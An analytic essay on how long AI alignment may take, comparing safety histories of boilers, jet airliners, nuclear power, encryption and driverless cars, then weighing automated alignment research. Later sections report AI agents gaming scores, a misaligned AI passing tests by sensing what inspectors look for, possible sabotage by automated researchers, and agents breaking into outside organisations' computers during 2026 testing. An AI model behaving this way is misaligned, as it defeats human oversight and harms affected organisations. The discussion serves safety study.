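Another way to estimate how long alignment might take is to look at dangerous technologies that people have tried to make reliable. The table covers boilers, jet airliners, nuclear power and post-quantum encryption, which is meant to keep messages secret even from someone with a quantum computer.

| Technology | First use | First major failures | First sound theory or standard | When failures became rare | Time from first use |
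|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American steamboat boilers | 1807 | 1816 | 1836–52 | About 1853 | 46 years |
| High-pressure boilers on land | About 1800 | 1803 | 1914 | Some time after 1914 | More than 110 years |
| Jet airliners | 1952 | 1953–54 | 1954–56 | About 1990 | About 40 years |
| Nuclear power | 1954 | 1979, 1986, 2011 | 1975 | Disputed | Disputed |
| Post-quantum encryption | 2016 | 2022 | 2024 | Too early to say | At least 10 years |

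The standard for "rare" differs by field. For steamboats, "rare" means fewer than one explosion per 200 million miles that passengers and crew travelled, and for airliners it means fewer than one death per million passenger boardings. A stricter standard would make the intervals longer.

### Boilers

High-pressure steam engines began exploding almost as soon as people started using them. One blew up at Greenwich in September 1803. The historian Richard Hills, quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), writes that the boy trained to run it had gone to catch eels, and that a labourer stopped the engine without releasing the safety valve.

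American steamboats had their first deadly explosion in 1816, nine years after Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful one. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, began studying the explosions in 1830 with federal money. Its researchers built a small glass boiler to watch the water, and blew up other boilers in an abandoned quarry. They found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, whereas some engineers had believed it produced a sudden burst of steam that tore the boiler apart.

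The Institute's work took almost seven years, and hardly anyone on the rivers read the report. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi write in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994) that the Institute printed only 500 separate copies, and that steamboat crews remained confused about why boilers exploded. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in his own report, and the government printed 10,000 copies of it.

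Effective regulation also took years. Congress passed a steamboat safety act in 1838, but it didn't say what inspectors should check, and boat owners paid the inspectors. A second act, in 1852, made inspectors test each boiler every year at one and a half times its working pressure. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the first act but a large one from the second. From 1853 to 1860, boilers exploded on average a little over a third as often as the earlier trend predicted.

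But most of the improvement came before the second act. Steamboats on the western rivers had 0.080 explosions per million person-miles in 1825, 0.008 in 1852 and 0.002 in 1860. One reason was the new "doctor pump", which kept supplying water to the boiler while the boat was docked. The old pumps ran off the engine's main shaft and stopped when the boat did. The fire kept burning while the water ran low, which exposed the metal and weakened it, so boilers mostly exploded at or near docks. Boatmen knew that low water was dangerous, but not why.

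*The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) says that the theory of heat and the practical improvement of engines both began in the early 1800s but didn't come together until the 1850s. By then, steamboats had already become about ten times safer per mile, which is encouraging for people who think developers can make AI safer by trial and error.

But annual deaths rose from about 30 in 1825 to 111 in 1860, and explosions from four to six, because traffic grew about 55-fold. In 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,500 people in the worst maritime disaster in American history. The falling rate did make each passenger safer. But if a single AI failure could kill everyone, developers would have to avoid every failure, while running more AI systems each year.

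Boilers on land stayed dangerous for much longer. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported that 170 exploded in the United States in 1880, killing 259 people. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, says more than 2,000 exploded in the decade after the society's founding in 1880. Since the country had about 100,000 boilers by 1890, an average of at least one in 500 must have exploded each year. Engineers knew far more than they had in 1830, but they were also running boilers at much higher pressures. A typical engine used steam at 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and 80 in 1890.

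After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers began drafting national rules, over the objections of some manufacturers and railroad managers. It finished its first boiler code in 1914. In 2001, boilers and other pressure vessels killed 12 people, and human error caused more than 90% of the injuries, according to official figures in ACHR News (2002).

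Leveson (1994), in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, compared the history of steam engines with her own field, software safety. She thought computers had so far caused few serious accidents because engineers had been cautious about letting them control dangerous equipment, and she warned that this restraint was disappearing. An AI system's clean record likewise partly reflects how little power people have given it, so the record may not last once they give it more.

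### Airliners

The British-built Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. One broke up in a storm near Calcutta exactly a year later, and two more broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954. Those two had made only about 1,290 and 900 flights.

Government investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to simulate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin burst because small cracks had spread through the metal. In the manufacturer's own tests, a section of the cabin had lasted many times longer. But engineers had previously put that section under unusually high pressure, which accidentally made the metal more resistant to cracking. The test therefore led them to overestimate how long the cabins that passengers flew in would last.

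The investigators explained the crashes within months. In 1956 American regulators added "fail-safe" design to their rules, meaning that an aircraft should survive the failure of any single major part. Making flying as safe as it is now took much longer, because accidents had many other causes. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT have calculated how many times passengers boarded an airliner for each passenger killed.

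| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk of air travel roughly halved every nine years. The last period includes both crashes caused partly by the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, so new designs can still bring back old kinds of failure.

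Explaining a failure is therefore very different from making a whole technology reliable. A few years of hard work might be enough to align superintelligence if it depends on one problem that researchers can reproduce in a laboratory. If it depends on many unrelated problems, the history of airliners after 1956 is a better guide to how long it would take.

### Nuclear power

A Soviet reactor at Obninsk began supplying electricity to a grid in 1954. American regulators couldn't wait for enough meltdowns to measure the risk, so they tried to calculate it. Their *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, came out in 1975. His team traced the sequences of faults that could melt a reactor's core, estimated how often each pump, valve or operator would fail, and combined the estimates. They concluded that a typical American reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown each year.

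In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary, after reviewers found that Rasmussen's team had understated how uncertain the figures were. Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The study had, however, been right to emphasise small leaks and human error, which many engineers had worried about less than a large pipe breaking.

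At Chernobyl in 1986, a design flaw caused the emergency shutdown to briefly increase the reactor's power instead of reducing it. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Backup generators protect a plant much less when one flood can disable them all than when they fail independently.

Counting these accidents, five power reactors have had major meltdowns in roughly 20,000 years of combined operation, or one in every 4,000 years of operation. This rate is five times the study's estimate, but it doesn't refute the estimate, because the study considered American designs and four of the five reactors were elsewhere. The industry had been producing power for 57 years when its third major accident happened. Whether nuclear power counts as reliable depends on whether one looks at meltdowns or at deaths, which have been few for the amount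 of electricity produced.

Like Rasmussen, alignment researchers need to estimate the risk of a disaster before they have many examples of it. He could look up how often pumps and valves had failed in other factories and power stations, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI's reasoning.

### Encryption

Encryption is the closest of the four fields to alignment in one respect, because its designers have to defeat intelligent opponents. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited researchers to submit encryption and signature methods that could resist quantum computers. It accepted 69 for review at the end of 2017. Researchers around the world then tried to break the candidates and published their results. The institute published the first three standards in August 2024.

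One of these candidates was SIKE, which was based on an idea that two mathematicians had proposed in 2011. It survived three rounds of the contest, and in July 2022 the institute kept it for a fourth. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Belgian university KU Leuven published an attack that could find a SIKE key in about an hour on an ordinary computer. They relied on a theorem that another mathematician had published in 1997, before SIKE was invented, but nobody had made the connection for 11 years.

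That February, Ward Beullens had shown that he could break one version of Rainbow, a method for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. Rainbow was one of seven finalists, and its basic design was 17 years old.

These cases partly support Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that experts can agree on a wrong answer for years. But they also support the contest, because reviewers broke both methods before they became standards, and nobody lost any secrets. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real internet connections in 2019, they combined it with ordinary encryption, so breaking SIKE alone would not have exposed the traffic. Alignment researchers could learn from both precautions, but outside review requires companies to publish enough of their methods for others to attack them.

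### How much testing it takes to rule out rare failures

Even when a technology is already safe, it can take a long time to find out. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing in each trial. Its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below some limit, testers need enough trials that a system at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of passing them all:

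*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

After 1,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that a system fails less than 0.3% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure.

American nuclear reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. By this formula, that record alone can only show that a reactor's yearly risk of a meltdown is below about 1 in 1,500. Confirming Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000 would take 60,000 meltdown-free reactor-years, or more than 600 years with today's American reactors.

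Software for aircraft has to meet a much stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued that testing could never show that software meets it. For programs whose failure could kill people, designers often wanted a failure rate of about one in a billion. If that means once in a billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take one computer about 340,000 years.

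Butler and Finelli's own example is ten times stricter, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers who ran one copy until it failed would wait 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, but Butler and Finelli said the equipment was so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

AI developers can do far more testing. A million copies of a model would together complete three billion hours of work in about four months. If testing an AI only meant running it for long enough, the largest companies could probably do it.

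Judging what the AI does is harder. Butler and Finelli point out that testers have to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. If the AI proposes a strategy for the next twenty years, it may take that long to find out whether the strategy was right. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the situations where people will use the system. A million copies doing ordinary office work would provide very little evidence about what one copy would do if it could take over a government, and even less if the model could detect that it was being tested.

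### Fixing faults as they appear

Developers fix each fault they find, so they may reach high reliability sooner than if they just ran the same program and waited. They might also be able to predict from their progress how reliable the next version will be.

Butler and Finelli checked this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was fixed, but on only 0.08% after its sixth. They fitted a trend in which each fix cut the failure rate by about three quarters. On that trend, the program would be reliable enough for their ten-hour flight after 23 fixes.

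But rarer bugs take longer to find. Testers will find a bug that causes a failure once in a thousand inputs fairly quickly, but they will almost never see one that causes a failure once in a hundred trillion. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take an average of 340,000 years at the program's normal speed. For the six programs, the time needed to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

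This suggests that alignment could progress rapidly at first and still have a very long final stage, as Roger Dearnaley expects. If developers make a model misbehave a thousand times less often in two years, they shouldn't assume that the next thousandfold improvement will also take two. They may find rare faults faster by searching for them, as the researchers who attacked SIKE did, than by waiting for them to appear.

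Engineers can also use several systems and hope that they don't all fail together. Butler and Finelli object that programs written by separate teams may still fail on the same inputs, so nobody can safely multiply their failure rates to estimate how often they will all fail at once. The argument applies equally to Anthropic's half-dozen alignment tests, and the generators at Fukushima are a physical example of the problem.

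Some researchers think this pessimism goes too far. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in every case. Even in Butler and Finelli's calculations, a program that receives only one input a day would need about 16 months of testing if each test took a tenth of a second, because testers could fit centuries of use into a short time. But an AI that made only one decision a day would probably make very complicated ones, which people couldn't check in a tenth of a second each.

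Airlines fly with software that nobody has tested for a billion hours. Regulators accept it because engineers can explain how it should behave, trace each requirement to a part of the code and show that a single fault won't bring down the aircraft. Developers could make a similar safety case for an AI only if they understood how it worked, so better interpretability might save far more time than extra testing.

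### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are a useful modern comparison because their developers have had fast computers, simulators and plenty of money. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that such cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to prove that they were no more deadly than human drivers. They based this on the US rate of 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

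Measuring the death rate would take much longer than just showing that it was below the limit. To know the rate to within 20%, researchers would need to see about 96 deaths. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven more than 270 million miles without a person at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths, because the minimum assumes there are none, whoever is to blame. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed somebody in one of the others. Counting that death would raise the minimum to about 435 million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved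 in only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, so a difference of one or two could easily be luck.

The evidence about injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. In September 2026 Waymo reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal ones. Earlier company figures, covering about 220 million miles, showed 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than expected, a reduction of 94%. This implies that Waymo had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 50, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to luck.

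These comparisons are Waymo's own, though the company also has to report crashes to federal authorities, and outside reviewers have checked some of the research. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the record is weaker evidence of how they would handle a snowstorm in the countryside. Waymo has also changed its software many times, and older versions drove many of those miles.

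In 2009, Google started the self-driving car project that became Waymo, which opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. After 17 years, Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers by most measures, but there is not yet enough evidence to say precisely how often they cause fatal crashes. AI companies replace their leading models every few months, which leaves far less time to learn about each one.

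### Russell's target

Transformer reported that Stuart Russell said AI systems must become "millions of times safer", referring to the risks people accept from nuclear reactors and asteroid strikes. He seems to have had a specific limit in mind, since he wants the chance of catastrophe to be below 1 in 100 million a year, according to Shortform's (2025) summary of a podcast interview.

The two statements are consistent if the present risk is at least a few per cent a year. A 2% risk would have to fall by a factor of two million to reach his target. At 25%, the figure Dario Amodei gives for things going very badly, the factor would be 25 million, although Amodei didn't say the risk was per year. If the present risk is one in a thousand, it would have to fall by a factor of only 100,000.

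Russell's target is 5,000 times stricter than Rasmussen's estimate for a meltdown, but a meltdown doesn't kill everyone. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million amounts to an average of 80 deaths a year, fewer than airliners cause in most years. It is also about the yearly chance of being hit by an asteroid like the one that killed off the dinosaurs.

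No other field in the table has come close to a millionfold improvement. Steamboat explosions per mile fell 37-fold in 35 years, and the risk of flying fell 39-fold in about 50. A millionfold improvement requires halving the risk 20 times, which would take about 130 years at the steamboats' pace and about 180 at the airliners'.

Using these timelines to forecast alignment would be a mistake, because software can improve suddenly, while boilers and aircraft have to get safer one part at a time. The program in Butler and Finelli's example became more than a thousand times as reliable after five fixes. A new way of training AI might also remove a whole class of failures at once.

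But developers could never confirm from a track record that they had met the target, because that would take 300 million years without a catastrophe. They would need an extraordinarily reliable argument for why the AI is safe. If the argument had a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, the overall risk could be nearly 1%, however small the calculated risk. Rasmussen's critics made much the same complaint about his confidence. A mathematical proof might leave less room for error, but people would still have to specify the right goal and describe the real world correctly.

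### How far the histories apply to alignment

If alignment took as long to become reliable as jet airliners did, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the work would finish in about 2062, far later than most of the forecasts for superintelligence. But this answer depends largely on the choice of fields. Boilers and airliners are famous in the history of safety partly because they killed so many people. A comparison with genetic engineering would give a much shorter timetable. Biologists agreed to suspend some experiments in 1974, met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss precautions, and had official American guidelines by 1976. As far as anyone knows, none of the disasters they feared has happened. That may be because they took wise precautions or because the experiments were less dangerous than they thought.

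The starting dates are flexible too. Passenger airlines were flying regularly by 1919, and counting from then would add 33 years to the interval for airliners. Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine in 1712, nearly a century before the earliest date for boilers in the table. For alignment, someone could count from Yudkowsky's work in 2001 or from the first superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. The histories show that several decades would be normal, but we can't get a reliable average from them.

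Modern researchers can test ideas and share results faster. The Franklin Institute needed years to learn things that an engineer could now simulate in an afternoon, and its findings took another decade to spread. An alignment researcher can publish a result today and have people in other countries testing it tomorrow. This should save many years, but Waymo had the same advantages and still took 11 years to open its service. Simulations also help only when people know enough to build them properly. The Comet's manufacturer had the same problem with a physical test.

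A bigger difference is that every other field could survive its failures, while a failure of alignment on the first critical try might kill everyone. This makes the histories too optimistic in one way, because engineers learned partly from disasters during the 40 or 50 years they needed. Alignment researchers would have to learn instead from weaker systems, deliberate experiments like those in the quarry, or theory.

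A faulty boiler would burst under the test pressure whether or not anyone was watching, so a boiler that passed was probably sound. A misaligned AI, however, might pass by detecting what the inspectors were looking for and adjusting its behaviour to match. The formula for ruling out rare failures would then no longer apply, because the system's behaviour in the trials would not be a fair sample of its behaviour afterwards.

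Cryptographers have long dealt with opponents who adapt, and they usually let the best available experts attack a method for years before trusting it. This works fairly well when the testers are about as capable as the people who will later try to break the method, though experts still took 11 years to find the flaw in SIKE. Testers of a superintelligence would have to anticipate an opponent cleverer than any of them.

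## Whether AI systems can shorten the research

People did the research that made boilers, airliners and encryption safer. AI companies hope to give much of alignment research to AI systems, which can run day and night in very large numbers. If that works, the decades that other fields needed may be a poor guide to how long alignment will take.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the team would build a trustworthy AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

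The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power. OpenAI hardly tried, so we can learn little from the episode about whether an automated researcher could solve alignment in four years.

Leike, now at Anthropic, still favours the approach. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he thinks a trustworthy AI researcher would be "much easier" to build than an aligned system smarter than people.

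OpenAI, too, is still trying to automate research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, which could also work on alignment. That is eight months after July 2027, the deadline OpenAI set in 2023 for solving the whole alignment problem.

### How much time a speed-up can save

AI will probably speed up some parts of the research much more than others. If AI does a share *f* of the work *k* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the total time is multiplied by:

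*(1 − f) + f ÷ k*

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much time it can save, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose alignment would take ten years without AI. If AI does 80% of the work twenty times faster, that part shrinks from eight years to about five months. The other two years remain, so the total is 2.4 years. If AI does only half of the work twenty times faster, the total is 5.25 years.

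| Share that AI speeds up | 20 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.25 years | 5.05 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 2.4 years | 2.1 years | 2 years |
| 95% | 1 year | 7 months | 6 months |
| 99% | 7 months | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |

If AI took over 80% of a ten-year research program, the remaining 20% would still take two years, however fast the AI was. That is more than three times the seven-month gap between American and Chinese models. If AI sped up its share of the work twentyfold, it would have to take over about 99% of the research for the whole program to fit into seven months.

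AI's share of the research has to be measured in calendar time, not person-years. AI could do 99% of the tasks and save very little time if everything had to wait for the other 1%. But an AI that thinks faster than a person might shorten some of the serial thinking that Soares says extra people can't shorten.

Conceptual work will probably be among the hardest parts to speed up. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes it from running experiments and from training particular systems to be more aligned. Conceptual work includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, so he counts test design as conceptual. An AI may quickly find a way to raise a score, but somebody first has to make sure that the score measures what it is meant to.

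Some experiments also take a fixed time, however fast the researcher thinks. If a fault appears only after an AI has spent a month on a project, each test of a remedy will take at least a month.

People then have to check the results. Suppose checking a piece of AI work takes a quarter as long as doing it by hand. In the 80% case, people would spend two years checking eight years' worth of work, and the total would rise from 2.4 years to 4.4.

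### Research that comes with a score

AI agents already do some alignment research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of other AI models. The behaviours included deception, cheating on tasks and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

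For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and try it on a small model for about half an hour, using a single chip. The agent then received a score based on three to five public tests. The agents could see each other's results but not the test questions, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

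The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026). The methods also improved results on a test the agents didn't know about, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

 

Chen and colleagues gave 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the people earned $150.

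But the people got only one attempt and couldn't improve their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities, so the human baseline for those faults was low. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison between people and agents.

Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference either. But people had still chosen the faults and the tests, and this mattered because when agents worked on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

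The agents also often repeated one another. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique. Their scores kept rising anyway, but a thousand such agents would probably be much less than 200 times as useful as five.

Another experiment came closer to what companies would need, because a slightly weaker model worked on a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. The model trained on that data scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, and the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. Sonnet had been optimising for that same audit, so the 65% may overstate how well its method works. The two models were also almost equally capable, so the result is weak evidence about larger gaps in capability.

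The work went quickly because each trial was short. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to appear only when an AI works for days. If every trial took a week, five agents would need about 30 weeks to try 150 methods. Running more trials at once would save time, but the agents would have fewer chances to learn from earlier ones.

### Research without a score

Agents do much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. One question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for AI use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' versions.

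The agents' two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents managed the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical problem themselves, but their judgement was poor. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of finding a better approach, and both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

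Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when it was run on one of the questions. Newer models may do better. Before the experiment, nearly all the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

In October, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reported that people still play a central role in directing research agents that create benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. This fits the other two results. Agents can raise a score with little human guidance, but they still need help designing a good benchmark.

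OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research division was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Yet people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These figures leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may be the hardest to judge.

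High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become important bottlenecks, as the formula predicts.

### Whether alignment would catch up

The same agents speed up capabilities research, so alignment could advance much faster and still finish too late. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

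METR considers the employees' estimate unreliable, according to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*. If both figures were right and AI caused all of the acceleration, the formula would imply that AI was speeding up only about half of the work. The calculation is rough because progress also depends on computing power.

METR measured capabilities, and there seems to be no comparable figure for alignment. Suppose alignment needs twelve years and AGI is three years away, so the world needs a nine-year delay. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, alignment takes three years and AGI takes nine months. Alignment still takes four times as long as AGI, but the delay needed falls to two and a quarter years, which might be much easier to agree on.

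If AI instead made capabilities research ten times as fast and alignment research only three times as fast, AGI would arrive in under four months and alignment would take four years. The necessary delay would be about 3.7 years rather than nine, but governments would have less than four months to arrange it.

AI systems may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research because capabilities are easier to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence about its alignment.

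The companies share this worry. OpenAI says it can't assume that alignment will keep pace. Anthropic warned investors in a filing that AI could speed up model development so much that the company can't develop and test safety measures fast enough, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

So few people work on alignment that a company could use AI agents to expand its alignment workforce by a far larger factor than its capabilities workforce, if it chose to. At $4 an hour, an agent running all year would cost about $35,000, so 10,000 would cost $350 million, plus the chips for their experiments. OpenAI did not deliver the computing power it promised for alignment research, which is a reason to doubt that companies will make this choice.

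### An AI that works on its own alignment

An automated alignment researcher would itself be imperfectly aligned, at least at first, and might deliberately sabotage the work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the research could go disastrously wrong even without sabotage.

One possible plan is for each generation of AI to help people judge whether the next is safe. A generation judged safe would then help to judge its successor, so an early mistake could affect every later judgement. If each judgement had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance of getting ten in a row right would be about 60%.

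An AI's research mistakes may be harder to notice than a person's. Training an AI on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that people spot and leave the ones they don't. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test" when the model being tested can see the filename, which would reveal the purpose of the test.

Ten papers written by AIs might all be wrong together, like Anthropic's half-dozen tests, because AIs with the same training are especially likely to share an assumption.

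In the experiment on ten faults, monitors found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Mostly, the agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance. This is a low rate, but Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The final reviewer used the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it might have missed the same things they did.

AI may still be able to do much of the checking. TheZvi's *AI #193* cites a finding that AI reviewers catch more than half of the major errors in papers, compared with 27% for human reviewers. This doesn't show that the AI reviewers' comments are more useful. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems as the human experts, but mixed them with minor complaints. Both papers in that study were bad, so it couldn't show whether the AI's own reviewer would have accepted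 a good one.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this on research problems that people have already solved but that the AI hasn't seen. Non-experts could judge the AI's answers with different kinds of help, and experts could then check which kind worked. The test would show whether people can supervise research somewhat beyond their own ability. It would be weaker evidence about a superintelligence, whose arguments even the experts might not follow.

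### When to spend the lead

A company in a race also has to decide when AI's help is worth stopping for. The roadmap that Greenblatt and a colleague wrote for Plan C, with its lead of one to twelve months, has four phases:

1. **Preparation** lasts until AI makes the labour that goes into AI research about three times as productive.
2. **Mitigation and elicitation** means reducing the risks from the AIs and getting as much useful safety work out of them as possible, while their capabilities keep growing.
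3. **The pause** begins when the AIs are capable enough to take over both AI development and safety research, if only people could trust them. The company stops increasing their general capabilities and works on making them trustworthy.
4. **After the handoff**, the AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors and make the strategic decisions.

Anthropic's employees would put the company well past the first phase, but their estimates may be far too high.

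The reason to pause late is that each month of the pause then produces more research. Suppose a company can stop for five months. If AI makes safety research twice as fast, the pause produces as much research as ten months would at the old pace. If the company waits until AI makes it ten times as fast, the same pause produces as much as more than four years would. But a tenfold gain is possible only if AI speeds up more than 90% of the work. If a fifth of the work stays at the old pace, a five-month pause can't produce more than 25 months of research.

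The roadmap advises against waiting much longer, because people would have to understand the research before they could trust the AIs with more power, and smarter AIs might produce results faster than people could follow. A company with an unusually large lead could stop sooner.

The company shouldn't spend its whole lead on the pause, because the AIs will need some of it afterwards to align their successors before a rival catches up. Greenblatt and his colleague think real developers will probably keep increasing capabilities past the right stopping point, and that the handoff will happen gradually as people become too slow to follow the work.

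A pause also has to move resources into safety. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, Astra. In the training work OpenAI tracked, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of that fall. OpenAI says computing power will naturally shift to other uses when new controls are introduced, so a company that wanted to use it for alignment would have to reserve it.

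Anthropic has already begun to give up some of its lead. At the end of November, Dario Amodei announced that the company would spend six extra weeks anchoring each new model in human values before large-scale training, according to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026). The policy runs until January, when the company will review it. Anthropic puts its lead over Chinese companies at six to twelve months, and the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

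If rivals didn't slow down too, four such delays would use up nearly six months of any lead. By the roadmap's reasoning, Anthropic should save most of that time until AI can make better use of it. But a company that keeps waiting may lose its lead before using any of it for safety.

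## Whether mistakes can be found and corrected in time

Developers can learn from a failure only if people survive it and someone notices it, finds the cause and fixes it before the next system arrives.

Haste makes the first three steps harder. Suppose a developer needs two months to notice a fault, one to explain it and three to fix it. If the developer releases one model a year, the fix will be ready for the next model, but if it releases one every two months, at least two more will come out with the same fault.

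Haste has much less effect on whether people survive, which depends mainly on what the AI can do and what people have let it control. A system that could overpower everyone would be just as dangerous if it had taken thirty years to build, unless people had used that time to align it or strengthen their defences.

Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on AI improving in small steps, so that developers can test their methods at each one. Shah and colleagues assume this will happen if computing power and research effort grow gradually, but they also find it plausible that AI will speed up its own development so much that people have very little time to react to problems. A developer could then pass through every level of capability without having time to fix what went wrong at any of them.

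### How quickly people found the failures of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers several times while their developers were testing them. These incidents give some idea of how long it takes to notice a failure.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | First known disclosure | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to the government | 84 days |
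| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 3–5 days |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest |

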